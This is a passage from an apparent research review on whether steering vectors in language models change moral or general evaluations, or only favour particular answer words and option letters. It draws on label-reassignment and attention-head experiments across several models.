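Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for a more general cause. Using 36 of these datasets and Llama-2-7B-Chat, they found that steering shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on about a third of the questions. The share was 3% in the best dataset and 50% in the worst. Steering worked best on datasets where the difference between the two hidden states pointed in a similar direction from pair to pair.

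Even in the most steerable datasets, the pairs agreed only modestly. Braun's thesis reports that a typical pair's difference was about twice as long as the average vector in those datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. The part the pairs share therefore makes up roughly a quarter of a typical difference's squared length in the best case and about 6% in the worst. Answer letters that alternate between A and B would produce this kind of scatter, and Braun treats the bias found by Tan and colleagues as one instance of it. His explanation is that many behaviours don't correspond to a single direction in the model. That is also a problem for the appraisal reading, at least in its simple form, where one vector carries one concept.

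Braun and colleagues also built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, adding instructions or worked examples and sometimes leaving out the answer letter. All seven kinds raised the average margin by similar amounts, but some of the vectors pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. The size of the increase is therefore poor evidence about what a vector contains.

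None of these datasets includes prompts that call for a verdict on an act, and answer words are even harder to balance in moral completions. An experimenter can balance "Yes" against "No" by rewording the statement, and A against B by swapping the options. But a completion of "Stealing a bicycle is morally" that condemns the act always uses "wrong" or a synonym, so the experimenter can't make a similar swap. A vector built from such completions will raise the probability of "wrong" however many pairs go into the average.

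## The case that steering moves a general evaluation, not a moral one

"Wrong" can describe a mistaken sum as well as an immoral act. So even if steering does more than raise the probability of that word, it could change an evaluation broader than a moral one. A model might use a single internal evaluation of good versus bad to judge a theft, a rude remark and a risky shortcut. A vector that shifts this evaluation would then shift the model's moral verdicts along with its verdicts on manners and risk.

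On this third reading, as on the appraisal reading, steering changes how the model evaluates a case, but the change extends beyond moral cases. If a vector built from pairs about stealing and lying makes a model judge theft more harshly, it should also make the model harsher about badly cut hedges and careless use of statistics. Testing this requires cases that require an evaluation but raise no moral question. Liga and Yu's neutral prompts, such as the one about the capital of France, require no evaluation. Yu and colleagues included social conventions, but only to build their vectors.

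### Pairs judged by different standards

Liga and colleagues supplied the missing cases by writing pairs of short phrases. Each pair has a better and a worse version that differ in one to three tokens.

| Kind of pair | Shared wording | Better version | Worse version | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | … a crying child at the playground | Comforting | Mocking | 80 |
| Prudence | … the tent before the first camping trip | Inspecting | Forgetting | 37 |
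| Etiquette | … the host when you arrive at a party | Greeting | Avoiding | 22 |
| Aesthetics | … the hedges in front of a historic mansion | Trimming | Hacking | 24 |
| Evidence | … a surprising statistic before citing it | Verifying | Trusting | 24 |
| Descriptive | The harvest after a season of … | steady rain | severe drought | 40 |

Five annotators, who did not know the intended categories, rated 242 pairs. Liga and colleagues kept the 227 that met their criteria, which included agreement by at least four annotators on which version was better and what kind of standard was involved. The annotators also rated how moral the difference was on a scale from 0 to 3. The moral pairs averaged 2.8, and the pairs about other norms averaged 0.2.

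Fourteen models then completed the phrases. In the two main formats, the prompt is a pair of priming sentences (one is "A sunny day at the beach is good"), then the phrase, then either "is morally" or just "is". The score S is again the total probability of 14 positive words minus that of 14 negative ones. The word lists are the same for every category and contain general words such as "good", "sensible", "bad" and "foolish", and a few moral ones such as "ethical" and "immoral". The gap of a pair is S for the better version minus S for the worse one. For example, if a model puts 60% on positive words and 10% on negative words after the phrase about comforting, S is 0.5. If it puts 15% on positive words and 55% on negative words after the phrase about mocking, S is −0.4, and the gap is 0.9.

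### Attention heads that serve every norm

To find the attention heads responsible for a verdict, Liga and colleagues ran each model on the worse phrase but copied in one head's output from the run on the better phrase. They measured that head's effect as the resulting change in S. They first did this on 73 older moral pairs and 32 descriptive controls, and picked the ten heads in each model whose effects on the moral pairs most exceeded their effects on the controls.

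In Llama-3.2-1B, Liga and colleagues found that attention heads had nearly the same average effect on moral pairs as on non-moral norms when both ended in "is morally", with a ratio of 1.03. With the first set of controls, the ratio was 2.25, and 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on moral pairs. But those controls ended in phrases such as "is typically" and had different answer words, so the first results could easily have been mistaken for evidence of heads that specialize in moral judgment.

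For the main test they divided each head's effect on a pair by the total over all heads:

share(h) = |effect of h| / Σ |effect of h′|

Liga and colleagues then compared the ten heads' combined share on the new moral pairs with their share on the other norms. A ratio above 1 would mean that the heads had a larger share on the moral pairs. Averaged over the 14 models, the ratio was 1.00 with "morally" in the prompt (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Before running the models, they had decided to treat any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as too small a difference to count as specialisation.

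The models also rely on these heads for other norms. Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages removed a median of 23% of the gap on moral pairs and 28% on the other norms, with "morally" in the prompt. Doing the same to ten random heads removed about 1%.

The evaluation seems to extend beyond conduct. In another set of pairs, something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle, and nobody's behaviour is at issue. Without the word "morally", the heads carried the same share on these pairs as on the pairs about norms. This result fits a general sense of how well or badly things are going for someone just as well as it fits a sense of what people ought to do.

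These heads also do more than favour the answer words. Their direct contribution to the logit difference between positive and negative words was only about 2% of the total, so nearly all of their influence passes through later parts of the model. On 400 scenarios from an outside dataset, ETHICS, removing the heads reduced the difference in score between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37 to 39%. Their role was less consistent when models chose between two lettered options. These results describe how models reach verdicts without steering. They make a shared evaluation a plausible target for a steering vector, but a vector could still bypass it.

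### What the word "morally" adds

The same study gives a reason to be careful with sparse autoencoder features that look moral. Liga and colleagues used 14 feature dictionaries, covering seven of the models, and found 37 to 222 features in each that separated moral prompts from neutral ones. On the new pairs, when the prompt ended in "morally", these features were 70 to 99% as active on descriptive phrases, such as the one about the harvest, as on moral phrases. Without that word, their activity on moral phrases fell to between 1 and 33% of what it had been with it.

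Tests with other wordings confirm that the features mostly detect a particular word at the end of the prompt. "Ethically" activated them about four fifths as strongly as "morally", "socially" about half and "logically" about a third. When "Morally speaking" opened the sentence and the prompt ended in "is", they were hardly more active than with no moral word. An experimenter who subtracts activations on neutral prompts from those on prompts ending in "is morally" would therefore get a vector that largely represents the word "morally". Liga and Yu's earlier vectors avoid this problem because both prompts in each pair end in that word. Yu and colleagues took their steering features from scenes that didn't contain the word, so this result doesn't count directly against those features.

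The dictionaries are also poorly suited to this purpose. With "morally" in the prompt, 13 of the 14 reproduced the difference between the two versions of a pair less accurately than simply assuming no difference would. The features may only detect words, and the model may represent moral content in a form that the dictionaries miss.

Including the word "morally" in the question also affects verdicts. With it, the median gap was 1.00 for moral pairs, 0.69 for other norms and 0.37 for descriptive pairs. Without it, the gaps were almost equal, at 0.71, 0.68 and 0.64. Much of the apparent special sensitivity to moral cases may therefore come from the wording of the question, since "morally" suits a moral case better than it suits a remark about hedges.

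### Steering along the stance direction

Liga and colleagues then steered the models with the stance direction, which is the average difference in hidden state at the last token of the prompt between the acceptable and the unacceptable version of a phrase. They computed it from half of the pairs and added it to the hidden states of the other half, multiplied by factors from −2 to 2. At three quarters of the model's depth, a factor of 1 raised the score of both versions of a pair by 40 to 240% of that pair's gap, typically 70 to 150%. This happened for moral, other normative and descriptive pairs in all 14 models, with and without "morally".

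Suppose that hacking the hedges scores −0.3 and trimming them scores 0.2. A shift of 100% of the gap, or 0.5, raises these scores to 0.2 and 0.7, so hacking the hedges now scores as high as trimming them did before.

The paper's main text describes the direction as an average over non-moral norms alone, but the appendix describes an average over both moral and non-moral norms. Only the first construction would directly show that a vector built without moral cases can move moral verdicts. The discrepancy probably matters little, because directions computed separately from moral and non-moral pairs had cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.94. Even directions from descriptive pairs were similar (0.62 to 0.88).

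The general reading predicts this result, but so does a push on the answer words. Every category uses the same 28 answer words, and Liga and colleagues recorded the hidden states just before the answer. As with the "is morally" completions, averaging preserves the difference between being about to output "good" and being about to output "bad", whether the phrases concern children or hedges. A vector containing only that difference would raise S for every kind of pair. The directions from different categories would also resemble one another, because they would all favour the same words.

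Another of the paper's experiments shows that this possibility is a serious one. A Jacobian lens estimates which words a hidden state will promote, using the average effect of the model's remaining layers. It can also be run backwards to find the direction that promotes a given set of words. In the eight models of up to 3 billion parameters, Liga and colleagues used the lens this way to find the direction that favours the 14 positive words over the 14 negative ones. They then reversed the part of the hidden state that lies along that direction.

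At three quarters of the depth, intervening on a direction defined only by answer words reversed most or all of the gap in five of the eight models. The effect was about equal across categories, much as it was for the stance direction. In Llama-3.2-1B with "morally", for example, the gap changed by 112% on moral pairs, 104% on other norms and 108% on descriptive pairs. By that depth, a model's evaluation and its readiness to output an evaluative word may be nearly the same thing, and a score based on those words can't separate them.

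### Steering along the category direction

Liga and colleagues' second vector, the category direction, is harder to explain as a push toward particular answer words. It is the average hidden state for moral phrases minus the average for phrases about other norms. It should represent whether a phrase concerns morality or another kind of norm, regardless of whether the act is acceptable.

The test measured the probability of words such as "morality" and "ethics" after prompts ending in "is a matter of". Adding the direction once, at three quarters of the model's depth, raised that probability by 6 to 39 percentage points in all 14 models. The probability rose for every kind of pair, so a steered model is more likely to call even a subject like the harvest a moral matter.

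When the prompt ended in a plain "is", the same kind of vector made evaluations more negative. Each step lowered the score by 5 to 51% of the gap in every model and for every kind of pair, and the drop was not consistently larger for moral pairs. The effect was less regular when the prompt included "morally".

A vector that only made moral vocabulary more likely would explain the first result but not the second. The positive list contains "moral" and "ethical", and the negative list contains "immoral" and "unethical", so raising all of these words would have roughly offsetting effects on the score. Instead, the effect of steering depended on the question. A change in how the model represents the phrase would explain both results. If the phrase now resembles the moral ones, "morality" becomes a better answer to what is at stake. The phrase also seems worse, because many of the moral phrases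 mention harm, even when the act is permissible, as in "stealing medicine for a dying child".

This is good evidence against the simplest kind of fixed push, but a more complicated one could still produce both results, because the two prompts were scored on different words. For example, a vector could always add 1 to the logit of "morality", add 0.5 to "bad" and subtract 0.5 from "good". The scores would then show "morality" rising after "is a matter of" and "good" falling relative to "bad" after "is", even though the vector changed the logits in the same way both times. Measuring all of these words after both prompts would show whether their logits move by constant amounts.

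The result also shows that a vector's name can mislead. A vector labelled "morality" would, in ordinary use, mostly have made models more negative about everything. Yu and colleagues' foundation vectors may also partly represent general badness, if their moral scenes were graver than the social-norm scenes. Xu and Sun raise a similar doubt about vectors named after one ethical theory, which may represent ethical reasoning in general.

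### A good–bad vector with the words held fixed

An experiment with no moral content gives better evidence that a general evaluation can do more than promote words. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) built a vector by taking the average hidden state on passages about contentment, relief and other pleasant states and subtracting the average on passages about distress, dread and other unpleasant ones. They tested whether the vector could make a model prefer one of two meaningless "zones", with names such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2".

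In the most informative version, the model writes several passages about each zone without steering. Berg and Kaiser then run the finished text through the model again and add the vector only while it processes the turns about one randomly chosen zone. They switch the steering off before asking the model to choose which zone to continue in. The visible text is the same in every condition, so the only trace of the steering is in the cache, the stored results of earlier computation that attention heads use when the model processes later tokens.

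Positive steering made models more likely to choose the steered zone and negative steering made them less likely, in proportion to the steering strength. Random directions had much smaller effects, centred near zero. The result was robust in five of the seven models. A bias toward particular words can't explain it, because the zone names and the choice of which zone to steer were random, and the vector was no longer active when the model answered. The effect was about as large when the passages described somebody else's visit. The models apparently attached the good or bad quality to the zone itself, which is close to evaluating it.

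This doesn't establish that the stance direction works in the same way. Berg and Kaiser averaged over whole passages about feelings and steered at the middle layer, whereas Liga and colleagues used the state just before a verdict and found their strongest shared effect later in the model. Liga and colleagues also found the shared evaluation in both base and trained models. But in the one model family that Berg and Kaiser followed through training, the hidden effect on choice was nearly absent in the base model and emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from preferred and rejected answers. A base model may therefore have a general evaluation that shapes its verdicts but has little influence on what it chooses.

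### How much is specific to morality

The models in Liga and colleagues' study do distinguish moral matters from other ones, but their verdicts depend little on this distinction. When a prompt gave five example sentences and then ended in "is a matter of", the words for the annotators' standard were the most probable in 81 to 92% of cases, against 20% by chance. Liga and colleagues then used the lens to find the direction that separates moral words from words for other standards, and removed it from the hidden state or replaced it with the direction for safety words. In seven of the eight models tested, this shrank the gap on moral pairs by 2 to 11%, and the gap on other pairs by less or not at all. When the prompt included "morally", only one model showed an effect this specific to moral pairs.

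Some of the features and neurons that respond more to moral pairs have effects of similar size. Removing these features lowered the moral gap by 5 to 10% in some of the smaller models, and removing these neurons lowered it by 5 to 9% in four Llama models. These drops occurred mostly when the prompt did not include "morally".

The neurons may be responding to the subject rather than to the moral standard. Liga and colleagues tested this with "twins" that differ only in who bears the consequences, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt (moral) or your own (prudential). In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the neurons identified as moral reduced the gap by 5.9% for the moral twin and 5.4% for the prudential one. The models' answers, however, did distinguish the twins somewhat. The gap was larger when other people bore the harm in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt format, and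 it was never smaller.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) appears to provide evidence of something more distinctively moral than a general evaluation. Reblitz-Richardson trained six linear probes, one for each moral foundation, to tell moral sentences from matched neutral ones. Each probe is a simple classifier whose weights define a direction in the model's hidden state. In OLMo-2 1B, the six directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, so they share a component. Six probes for non-moral concepts, including tense, grammaticality and sentiment, averaged only 0.013.

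The comparison shows that the shared component is not a by-product of the method, but not that it is moral. There is no reason to expect tense and sentiment to have anything in common, whereas sentences about cruelty, betrayal and degradation are all emotionally charged, which could explain the component. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the deciding control would be a set of non-moral but equally charged concepts, and did not run it. If six probes for prudence, manners and similar standards shared just as large a component, that would support the view that the component is a general evaluation.

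The corresponding control for steering is simple to describe. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) proposes building one direction from morally positive histories and another from histories that are favourable but not moral, each compared with neutral ones. The experimenter adds each direction to the same decisions, at the same layers and tokens and with the same magnitude, and subtracts:

moral specificity = effect of the moral direction − effect of the favourable direction

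In Liga and colleagues' models, the directions from moral pairs and from other norms are so similar that the subtraction would probably leave only a small moral effect.

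## Reassigning the answer labels: does the effect follow the meaning or the letter?

Liga and colleagues used the same answer words for every phrase. Gao and colleagues instead built their NormBank vectors with A as "taboo", B as "normal" and C as "expected", then gave the letters new meanings while keeping the vectors and scenarios fixed. If the vectors change the model's appraisal, their effect should move to whichever letter now has the target meaning, but if they push the model toward particular letters, the effect should stay on those letters.

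### Keeping the vector and changing the key

Gao and colleagues used four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each model they built three vectors: from taboo to normal, from taboo to expected and from normal to expected. They averaged over up to 2,048 pairs of scenarios to build each vector and tested it on 512 other pairs. No combination of setting and behaviour, such as cooking on a boat, occurs in both sets. Adding any vector disturbs a model, so for the main results they subtracted the average effect of five random vectors of the same length.

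There are six ways to assign three labels to three letters, the original one and five alternatives. For each assignment, Gao and colleagues measure how steering changes two margins:

semantic-label effect = change in [log P(identifier that now means the target) − log P(identifier that now means the source)]

extraction-index effect = change in [log P(identifier in the target's old place) − log P(identifier in the source's old place)]

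The source is the label that the vector leads away from, and the places are the first, second and third positions in the list A, B, C. The extraction-index advantage is the second effect minus the first. The two effects are equal under the original assignment, so they can differ only under the alternative assignments.

The definition refers to places instead of letters because Gao and colleagues also replace A/B/C with X/Y/Z or 1/2/3. They treat X and 1 as the counterparts of A, Y and 2 as those of B, and Z and 3 as those of C. Their own example takes the vector from taboo to expected and tests it on this list:

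| Line in the prompt | Identifier | Place in X, Y, Z | Current meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z | third | normal |
| 2 | X | first | expected |
| 3 | Y | second | taboo |

If the effect follows the meaning, X should gain on Y. If it follows the order of the identifiers, Z should gain on X, because "expected" had the third identifier and "taboo" the first when Gao and colleagues built the vector. If it follows the line on which an option appears, Y should gain on Z, because "expected" was then on the third line and "taboo" on the first.

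Suppose steering changes the log probabilities of X, Y and Z by 0.2, −0.3 and 0.9. The semantic-label effect is then 0.5, the extraction-index effect 0.7 and the row effect −1.2. In this arrangement the three effects always sum to zero, so no vector can make all three positive.

### The letter keeps most of the effect on NormBank

| Assignment of labels to A, B and C | Extraction-index effect | Semantic-label effect |
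|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Five alternatives | 3.00 to 4.13 | −0.97 to 2.18 |

Under the original assignment, steering multiplied the odds of the target letter against the source letter by about 100 (e^4.63). When the letters' meanings changed, most of this effect still followed the letters. Under all five alternative assignments, the effect measured by letter was larger than the effect measured by meaning, by 1.95 to 4.04. Where the effect measured by meaning was negative, steering towards a verdict made that verdict less likely.

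Three of the alternatives only swap two letters. For one of the three vectors, this swaps the source and the target, so any rise in one margin is by definition an equal fall in the other. Gao and colleagues repeated the analysis without these cases, and the index was still ahead.

The ranges in the table allow a rough estimate of how much of the effect follows the meaning. Let s again be the part of the push that follows the meaning and a the part that follows the letter, so that s + a = 4.63. Over all six assignments, each letter stands for the target as often as for the source, so the letter part adds nothing, on average, to the margin for the target meaning. But it adds a under the original assignment, so it must add −a/5 on average under the other five. By the same reasoning, the meaning part adds −s/5 on average to the margin for the old letter:

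average index effect over the five alternatives = a − s/5 = 4.63 − 1.2s

That average must lie between 3.00 and 4.13, which puts s between about 0.4 and 1.4. If the two parts add up, between 9 and 29% of the effect follows the meaning, averaged over the four models. A vector whose effect partly follows the meaning can still have a negative semantic-label effect, because the letter part is several times larger and pushes the other way under some assignments.

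A vector read just before the answer could hardly avoid containing the letter, given how models seem to answer such questions without steering. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained simple classifiers to read the winning option from a model's hidden states, then shuffled the option letters. Just after the last option, the classifiers still identified the winning content but no longer its letter. Close to the answer it was the other way round. The models apparently choose an option first and look up its letter late, and Gao and colleagues record their vectors after that has happened. (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, report a parallel from medicine: features that respond to medical content are active over the case description but inactive at the token before the answer letter.)

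### Separating the identifier from its line

In the experiment above, A is always on the first line and C on the third, so a vector that favours the third line would look like one that favours C. Gao and colleagues therefore tested each vector on every combination of the six assignments, the three sets of identifiers and the six orders of the lines, which gives 108 conditions per vector.

A model's answers can follow the meaning only if the model interprets the new key correctly. To check this, Gao and colleagues asked each model nine questions about each key without any scenario, such as which identifier means "taboo". A key passed if the model got at least eight right and preferred the correct identifier for every label. Of the 72 combinations of model, assignment and identifier set, 62 passed. All ten failures involved Llama or Mistral with letter identifiers, and Llama passed with only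 two of the six X/Y/Z keys. The results below exclude the failed combinations. Including them changes some effect sizes but does not change any model's ordering.

| Model | Meaning | Index | Line | Index, A/B/C only | Index, X/Y/Z only | Index, 1/2/3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 | 2.66 | 1.55 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 1.42 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
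| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 | 4.68 | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 | 3.36 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

(The first three columns of numbers average over all identifier sets. Llama's 1.42 is worked out from its other averages.)

The line an option appears on explains little in Llama, Mistral and Gemma. In all four models, the index effect is larger than the line effect.

These averages include the original assignment, so the −a/5 term from the earlier calculation cancels. Qwen and Gemma passed every check and kept all their conditions, so a vector that only favoured certain identifiers would score zero for meaning in those models. Gemma's score of 0.53, about a quarter of the sum of its three effects, is therefore evidence that the effect partly follows meaning. Llama shows almost no effect of meaning.

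Qwen is the exception, with a larger effect for meaning (2.20) than for the index (1.55). Better understanding of the keys probably doesn't explain this, because Gemma passed the same checks and still showed a larger effect for the index. The index effect was also larger in Qwen when Gao and colleagues used only A/B/C, left out the original assignment and measured effects as changes in probability.

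The last three columns show how closely the index effect is tied to the letters in the construction prompts. Replacing A/B/C with X/Y/Z leaves 8–58% of the effect, depending on the model, and replacing them with digits leaves 5–16%. The effect is slightly larger with digits than with X/Y/Z in Gemma, but declines steadily in the other three models. If semantic-label effects are not negative with the new identifiers, most of the index's lead in Gemma must come from A/B/C alone.

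Some of the effect carries over to X/Y/Z, which is surprising because neither X nor Z appeared as an option when the vector was built. One possible reason is that models partly represent an option by its number in the list. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) describes attention heads in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that help to output the correct answer letter. These heads encode something like "Nth item in an enumeration", although this only partly explained their behaviour once the labels were randomised. A vector containing "third item" should favour C, Z and 3 about equally, so the steep decline suggests that most of the effect depends on the letters themselves. Gao and colleagues are right not to infer from their results that the models have an abstract index variable.

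### Do the models judge the scenarios at all?

Without steering, the four models classified between 47 and 51% of NormBank scenarios correctly, averaged over the six assignments, compared with 33% for guessing. That is a weak basis for a study of judgment. If a model barely evaluates a scenario, the vector can capture little of that evaluation, and the letter may dominate the effect only for that reason.

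The models' errors are partly due to the dataset. Ziems and colleagues trained a smaller model, RoBERTa, specifically on NormBank and reached 75%. Outside raters who checked a sample of the human-written entries judged only 55% of the situations to be correctly labelled. Ziems and colleagues trace many such disagreements to differences in background. For example, one annotator knew that Cambodians honour their ancestors at New Year and marked it as normal, while another marked it as unexpected. Some of the models' errors are probably disagreements of this kind.

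Gao and colleagues address this worry by restricting each model to the pairs it solves without steering under all six assignments. To solve a pair, a model must judge both scenarios correctly. Their correct verdicts differ, so a model that always gives the same verdict can't solve any. Across the four models, 309 of the 1,536 test pairs qualify.

| Test pairs | Index effect | Index advantage | Implied semantic-label effect |
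|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.37 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Both scenarios right under the original assignment | 1.43 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| Both right under all six assignments | 1.46 | 0.43 | 1.03 |

(These figures are averages over the four models in the 108 conditions.)

The index part is still larger than the semantic part on pairs the models answer correctly, so the reply's main point holds. But the semantic part grows by about 30% on these pairs, from 0.79 to 1.03. Further restricting the pairs to the half on which the models were most confident changes almost nothing. Vectors seem to act somewhat more through meaning when a model's judgment is firm, so results from models that answer half of the items wrongly may understate the semantic part.

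### Attention heads, logic and rules of thumb

Gao and colleagues repeated the NormBank experiment with a second steering method, modelled on inference-time intervention (ITI). It trains a classifier on the output of each attention head, picks the heads whose classifiers best separate the two labels, and adds a vector to those heads only. The effect followed the letter even more closely than with the first method. It was 7.54 under the original assignment. Under the five alternative assignments, the index effect stayed between 6.26 and 7.34, while the semantic-label effect ranged from −3.05 to 1.71 and was positive in only two. By the earlier calculation, about a tenth of the effect follows the meaning.

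This average covers three models. Gao and colleagues excluded Llama because adding the vectors did not raise the target's margin, even under the original assignment. Yet the best head's classifier in Llama distinguished the labels 78.5% of the time. Evidently, steering cannot always use a distinction that a classifier can read from a model's activations to change the answer.

The second replication used a task unrelated to norms. Its dataset, MNLI, consists of sentence pairs in which the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Across the five alternative assignments, the index effect averaged 2.26 and the semantic-label effect 0.99, and the index effect was larger in all five. Letter-following is therefore not limited to moral or social verdicts.

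The models again differed in a way the average doesn't show. In Gemma, Mistral and Llama, the effect followed the index more than the meaning under every alternative assignment, by an average of 3.09, 2.65 and 1.27 respectively. In Qwen, it followed the meaning more under every one, by an average of 1.97. Qwen was also the most accurate model without steering (61 to 83%, depending on the assignment). But Gemma got 64 to 67% right and had the largest index advantage, so a model's ability to do the task doesn't guarantee that steering follows the meaning.

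Social Chemistry 101 gave the opposite result. The models judged a bare action as bad, ok or good, and the construction prompts assigned these labels the letters A, B and C. Under the five other assignments of letters to labels, steering raised the probability of the target meaning by 7 to 20 percentage points more than random vectors did (the semantic-label effect). The index effect was smaller under every assignment, ranging from −2 to 10 points. The semantic-label effect was positive in all four models under four of the five assignments.

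This dataset may be the most relevant to moral judgment, since "bad" and "good" are closer to a moral verdict than NormBank's "taboo" and "expected". The appraisal reading would be easier to defend if vectors followed the meaning when the question is evaluative and the letter when it is not.

The experiments differ in too many other ways to support that conclusion. For Llama, Mistral and Gemma, Gao and colleagues took the vectors from about the middle of the model on Social Chemistry 101, but from three quarters of the depth on NormBank and MNLI. On NormBank, too, the index no longer leads when the vectors come from the middle layers. The strength, the prompts and the way of pairing cases also changed. Running Social Chemistry 101 at three quarters of the depth would show whether the dataset or the layer is responsible.

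### When the letters are gone

If the NormBank vectors contained only a preference for certain answer letters, they should have no systematic effect when the model answers without those letters. Gao and colleagues tested this with two further formats. In one, the model answers with the label itself ("taboo", "normal" or "expected"). In the other, it answers with an invented codeword, after being given a key in which "dax" means taboo, "blicket" normal and "wug" expected. In a separate check, all four models decoded the codewords without error.

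The formats have different scales, so Gao and colleagues divide each average shift by its spread across pairs:

| Answer format | Standardised effect on the target meaning | Positive combinations of model and vector |
|---|---|---|
| Original letters | 4.94 | 12 of 12 |
| A and C swapped | 0.00 | 6 to 8 of 12 |
| Direct words | 5.49 | 12 of 12 |
| Codewords | 4.71 | 12 of 12 |

(The counts for swapped letters vary with the random vectors used for comparison.)

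The vector has no consistent effect on the target meaning when A and C are swapped, but the same vector favours that meaning when the answers are words it was not built on. This is the best evidence on NormBank that the vectors contain information about more than the answer letters.

The direct-word answers are the less convincing half of the evidence, because the construction prompts spell out the labels beside the letters, so a vector built from them might favour the word "taboo" as well as the letter A. To test the effect of pushing on the words alone, Gao and colleagues built a vector from prompts that contain no scenarios or options, only a reference label, such as "taboo", followed by "Answer:". They subtracted the hidden states for one label from those for another and scaled the result to the length of the ordinary vector.

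This label-word vector raised the target's margin by 2.62 with direct words, close to the ordinary vector's 2.85, but by only 0.11 to 0.28 in the other formats. An effect on direct words therefore does not require a changed appraisal. The codeword results are more informative, because the ordinary vector's effect carries over to "dax" and "wug", while the effect of pushing the label words hardly does.

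Two things weaken the codeword result. First, the standardised effect measures how consistent a shift is, so a tiny shift that hardly varies from pair to pair can score as high as a large one. Second, the printed key lists the codewords in the construction order, with taboo first and expected last, so a vector that favours the third item in a list would favour "wug" because of its position rather than its meaning. On NormBank, the line effects were small in three of the four models, so this explanation is unlikely for those three but remains possible for Qwen. A key in scrambled order would settle the question. On Social Chemistry 101, codewords separated the two accounts poorly, because steering raised the probability of the target by 7 points on the semantic measure and 6 on the index measure.

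Even a vector that follows the meaning of the labels may not change how the model appraises the scenario. It could make the model choose whichever option means "expected", regardless of the scenario. The label-word vector is some evidence against this, because it was the vector most likely to have that effect and it didn't. A stronger test would compare matched scenarios to see whether the effect of steering depends on the details that make one case acceptable and another not.

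### Vectors built with balanced letters

An obvious objection to the NormBank experiment is that Gao and colleagues put the letter into the vector themselves, because their construction prompts never vary the key. Tan and colleagues randomised the key to avoid extracting a vector for "A" against "B". The NormBank experiment shows what can happen without randomisation, but not whether the letter still matters with it.

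The control vector averaged over all six assignments gives a partial answer. Gao and colleagues scaled it up to the length of the ordinary vector and tested it in the same 108 conditions. The index advantage fell in every model. In Llama and Gemma, the effect now followed the meaning instead of the index, and in Qwen, where it had already followed the meaning, it did so more strongly. On average, the effect went from following the index by 0.58 to following the meaning by 0.96. Mistral kept a small index advantage of 0.17.

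Balancing the labels greatly weakened the effect in the original format, from 4.62 to 1.26. The effect on direct words rose from 2.85 to 3.91, a factor of 1.37. Averaging shortens the vector because the letter parts cancel, and restoring its length multiplies what remains by 1.24 to 1.48. This rescaling alone would produce about the same increase, so the increase doesn't mean that balancing captured more of the meaning.

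The same correction gives a second estimate of the semantic part. Dividing 1.26 by a typical stretch of 1.35 gives about 0.9, a fifth of the original effect, which is within the range of 9 to 29% calculated from the reassigned letters. The two estimates come from different vectors, so their agreement gives some reason to trust the simple assumption that the two parts add. Under that assumption, steering NormBank verdicts with the unbalanced vector multiplies the odds of the target letter by 100, and the semantic part alone would multiply them by about 2.5.

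Gao and colleagues also tested the vectors that Panickssery and colleagues published for two Llama 2 models. For hallucination and refusal, swapping the letters A and B in the test questions left 94 to 110% of the effect. Unlike with NormBank, the effect seems to follow the meaning almost entirely, but the average could hide a preference for one letter. If the behaviour is option A in about half of the test questions, it is still option A in about half after the swap, so such a preference would cancel out both times. Detecting it requires comparing the questions where the behaviour is option A with those where it is option B, as Tan and colleagues did with their own balanced vectors.

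## Where in the model the label-bound part of the effect arises

A language model processes text from left to right, so the hidden state at a token can reflect only that token and the ones before it. In the NormBank prompts of Gao and colleagues, the scenario comes before the answer key. At the last token of the scenario, the scenario-end position, the model may already have evaluated the behaviour, but it can't yet represent that "A" means taboo, so a vector read there can't contain the answer letter. A vector read at the pre-answer position can contain the letter, because the model has by then processed the key and is about to output its answer.

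Depth matters because models seem to look up the letter late. Wong and colleagues tested this by taking the part of the hidden state that identifies the winning option in one run and copying it into another run. Copying it at the end of the option list or at the word "Answer" had almost no effect on the second run's answer. Copying it at the opening bracket just before the letter raised the logit of the first run's letter to at least its level in the first run.

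Sparse autoencoder features that promote particular output tokens are also more common in later layers. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found that in two Gemma 2 models these features are nearly absent from the first half of the layers and become common in the last third. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports that their share of features rises from near zero in the first layers to over 50% at the last. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) traces the largest increases in the chosen option letter's logit to a few late layers.

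The hidden state just before the model answers may hold little information about the case itself. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used hidden states to predict whether a medical case was an emergency. Their predictions were almost perfect from the states over the case text, but less accurate from the state just before the answer letter. At that position in two Gemma 3 models, features that respond most to the answer instructions made up over 91% of the direct contributions to the letters' logits.

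### The letter takes over with depth

Gao and colleagues repeated the NormBank test at four depths, each time reading the vector from the same layer they added it to. They rescaled every vector to the length it had at 75% depth. Each effect here is one option's gain in probability (not log probability) minus another's, with the three options' probabilities summing to one.

| Depth | Effect with original letters | Index effect | Index advantage | Implied semantic-label effect |
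|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.238 | 0.065 | −0.061 | 0.126 |
| 62.5% | 0.241 | 0.130 | 0.098 | 0.032 |
| 75% | 0.305 | 0.215 | 0.236 | −0.021 |
| 87.5% | 0.171 | 0.160 | 0.208 | −0.048 |

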